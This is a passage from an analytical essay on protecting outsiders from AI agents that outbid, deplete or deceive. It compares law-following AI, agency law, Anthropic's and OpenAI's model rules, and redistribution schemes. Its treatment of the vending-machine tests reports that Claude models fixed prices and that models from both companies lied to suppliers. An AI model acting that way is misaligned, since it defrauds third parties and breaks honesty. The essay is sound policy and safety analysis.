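Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), want designers to build agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. They contrast such agents with *AI henchmen*, which are loyal to their principals and will commit crimes for them. The law would place duties on the agent itself, as it does on a human employee, without having to give it rights.

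Making an agent follow the law would protect outsiders better than punishment alone. Suppose a fraud would earn the agent's company 2,000, with a 10% chance of a fine of 5,000. The expected fine is only 500, so an agent indifferent to outsiders commits the fraud. A law-following agent refuses, even if nobody would ever find out.

Punishment may also become less effective as agents spread. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, might not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and operates at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and settle who is liable for them.

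Agency law already gives outsiders some protection. Under American law, an agent who defrauds or injures a third party is liable even when following the principal's orders, and the principal is often liable too. But the agent owes its duty of loyalty only to the principal. A human buyer would have wronged the chlorine distributors by lying to them, but not the town just by wanting the same chlorine. A software buyer has no money of its own to pay damages, so its victims have to pursue the company.

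Law-following agents would refuse to forge a notice cancelling the town's order or to threaten its waterworks, since fraud and extortion are crimes, but they would still outbid the town. The law forbids theft and fraud because the owner has not consented, or has consented only because of a lie. Outbidding is legal because a sale normally needs only the consent of the buyer and the seller, not of the people who go without.

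Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks whether the instruction has implicit limits. A law-following agent might buy every electric fan in a region before a heatwave and resell them at five times the price. Price-gouging laws in many American states would forbid this once the governor had declared an emergency, but before then it would often be legal.

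Legislators can close gaps like this one. Under the US Defense Production Act, the government can designate a material as scarce, which makes it a crime to hoard more than one reasonably needs. In March 2020 it designated face masks and ventilators, among other things. If it had done the same for chlorine in February, a law-following agent would have bought less. But a government has to notice a shortage before it can act, and by then an agent may have emptied the warehouses, which could take it only an afternoon.

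Law-following agents would be especially valuable inside governments, where they could refuse to help with a coup, as human soldiers sometimes have. That protection is weaker if the plotters can change the law first. Laws are vague in places and differ between countries. An agent that knows the law may also ignore it, as Claude Opus 5 did when it fixed prices in the vending-machine tests.

### What developers ask of their models

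Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh the interests of people who are not its principals. It should also be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous in return, but may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. It does not have to follow their instructions.

The standard for honesty is stricter. Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, which rules out even the white lies many people consider polite. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seemed harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. The standard would protect the distributors if Claude always met it, but Opus 5.5 did not.

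The town has less protection because it never takes part in the conversation. Anthropic's guidance on non-principals mostly covers people and agents that Claude encounters while doing a task, such as the other side in a negotiation. To help the town, Claude would have to rely on its broader aims to do work that is good for society as well as for its principals, and to avoid severe or irreversible harm even if someone asks for it. Anthropic also wants Claude to follow a business's unexplained instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, but to give less benefit of the doubt when the potential harm is greater. A pool-supply company has an obvious reason to buy chlorine, and Claude can't tell from the order alone that anyone will go short.

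OpenAI's approach gives its models less freedom to act on their own view of the public good. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but should never act directly on that aim unless someone tells it to. It must not enforce laws or morality, such as by reporting its user to the authorities. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague to make peace. The spec also prohibits high-risk activities such as hacking, deception and acquiring resources, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. This prohibition protects outsiders only until somebody with enough authority gives permission, though other rules could still forbid a particular deception.

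The October 2026 version is more explicit about other people. According to Newsroom America, minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and the new defaults include following relevant social norms. Anyone who checked who else bought from the distributors could have foreseen the town's shortage, so the agent would have some reason to raise it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects to some of the changes. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. According to Claude Opus, this would make no practical difference, given what users could already do, but Mowshowitz was still sad to see it. OpenAI also cut back a section on loving humanity, and Mowshowitz argues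 that this was never just a matter of style.

One rule that stays at the highest level is that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if they suspect they are in a simulation or a test. A model that follows this rule can't excuse cheating a supplier by deciding the supplier is fictional. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects.

OpenAI's approach is meant to keep the company from deciding moral questions for everybody who uses its models. It also helps when a model is wrong about the facts. The waterworks might have a full store of chlorine that the agent doesn't know about, in which case refusing to buy would hurt the company the agent is buying for and help nobody. OpenAI points out that published rules let outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake, which makes the rules easier to criticise and improve.

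Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to relying on rules, because rules leave gaps. The gaps matter a great deal to outsiders, since an indifferent agent will exploit them. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If Claude always had to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even when this did the person no good, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to.

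Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches overlap. Anthropic accepts that clear rules work best when mistakes would be severe, when a model's judgment may be unreliable, or when people could exploit a lack of firm commitments. OpenAI says it does not expect to reduce everything that matters to explicit rules. The vending-machine results do not show that either approach works better, since models from both companies lied to suppliers.

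In a case like the town's, the most useful behaviour may be to tell the principal, which both companies could accept. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences". A purchasing agent could report that its order would probably leave the waterworks short and ask whether to go ahead. Most owners would probably then buy less or call the town. This would restore some of the concern that is lost when generous people act through a company. It would fail if the owners did not care, or if they received so many warnings that they stopped reading them.

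### Changing prices, incomes and ownership

Governments can also protect outsiders without changing the agents. In the worked example with a fixed supply of 1,000 units, the principals' 9,000 pushed the price to 10, so each of the 100 outsiders could buy only one of the 2 units they needed. Suppose the government taxes the principals 1,000 and gives 10 to each outsider. If the outsiders spend all of this on the necessity, the price stays at 10 and each of them gets 2 units.

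A fixed payment stops working as the principals get richer. If they have 18,000 to spend before tax and the payment stays at 10, the price rises to 19 and each outsider gets barely more than one unit. To buy a fifth of the supply, the outsiders need a fifth of all the money spent on it, however large that sum becomes. A basic income that rises with average prices would also be too little if AI made most things cheaper while land and energy became more expensive.

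The government could instead guarantee the goods themselves. If it reserved 200 units for the outsiders, each outsider would get 2, however much the principals could afford, and the principals would pay 11.25 per unit for the remaining 800. Britain rationed food for everyone from 1940 to 1954 for similar reasons. But officials have to know what people need, and outsiders may end up with no more than the guaranteed minimum.

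Someone with authority over a shared resource can also decide who gets it first, as the lead agent did with the computing budget in *Worse Together*. Under the US Safe Drinking Water Act, for example, a waterworks that cannot get enough chlorine can apply to the Environmental Protection Agency for a certificate of need, and the federal government can then order a supplier to provide it. An American town in this position would have a remedy if it applied before its tanks ran low.

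Taxes can discourage depletion too. A fee on each gallon pumped from an aquifer gives even an indifferent agent a reason to save water. Job losses are harder to tax, because a tax on every job an agent replaced would also discourage useful inventions. It is usually simpler to let firms automate, tax their profits or the land they use, and pay the people who lost their jobs.

Shared ownership gives people a claim that doesn't depend on their work. In the worked example, outsiders were safe if each owned the 2 units they needed. People who can't easily own a resource directly can own part of a fund that does. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But the dividend still depends on politics, and in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap.

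Giving people shares that they control themselves avoids this problem but can let a few buyers accumulate them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers acquired large holdings. A government could forbid such sales, but then people could not sell their shares in an emergency.

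AI companies could also promise in advance to share their gains. The *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would commit a company to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Signing costs little while such profits seem unlikely, but if they did arrive, a court would have to enforce the promise against what might be the richest company in history.

All of these measures need a government or court that is willing and able to act, which is less likely if people have already lost their political influence. The measures also tend to protect only a country's own citizens. A country may tax its AI companies to support its citizens but do nothing for a family abroad that those companies have outbid for grain. Redistribution also gives little protection against force or deception, since an AI could still gain by defrauding people who have a guaranteed income.

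The table shows which harms each proposal would reduce if it worked as its supporters intend and every agent adopted it.

| Proposal | Force | Deception | Depletion | Outbidding | Loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, but depends on the function | Usually, but depends on the function |
| Partial ordering of agreed preferences | Yes | Mostly | Where people agree | Only for basic needs | No |
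| Penalty on changes in the agent's own abilities | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Large purchases only | Rarely |
| Reward for what others can still do | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Large purchases only | Partly |
| Law-following AI and agency law | Mostly | Fraud, but not every lie | Where the law protects the resource | Only under special laws | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Yes | Partly | If the agent notices | Rarely |
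| OpenAI's Model Spec | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | If the agent notices and the user agrees | Rarely |
| Taxes and cash payments | No | No | If the tax covers the resource | If payments keep up with prices | Yes |
| Guaranteed goods | No | No | Rarely | Yes, for those goods | Partly |
| Shared ownership | No | No | If the owners limit use | Yes, for what people own | Yes, while it pays enough |
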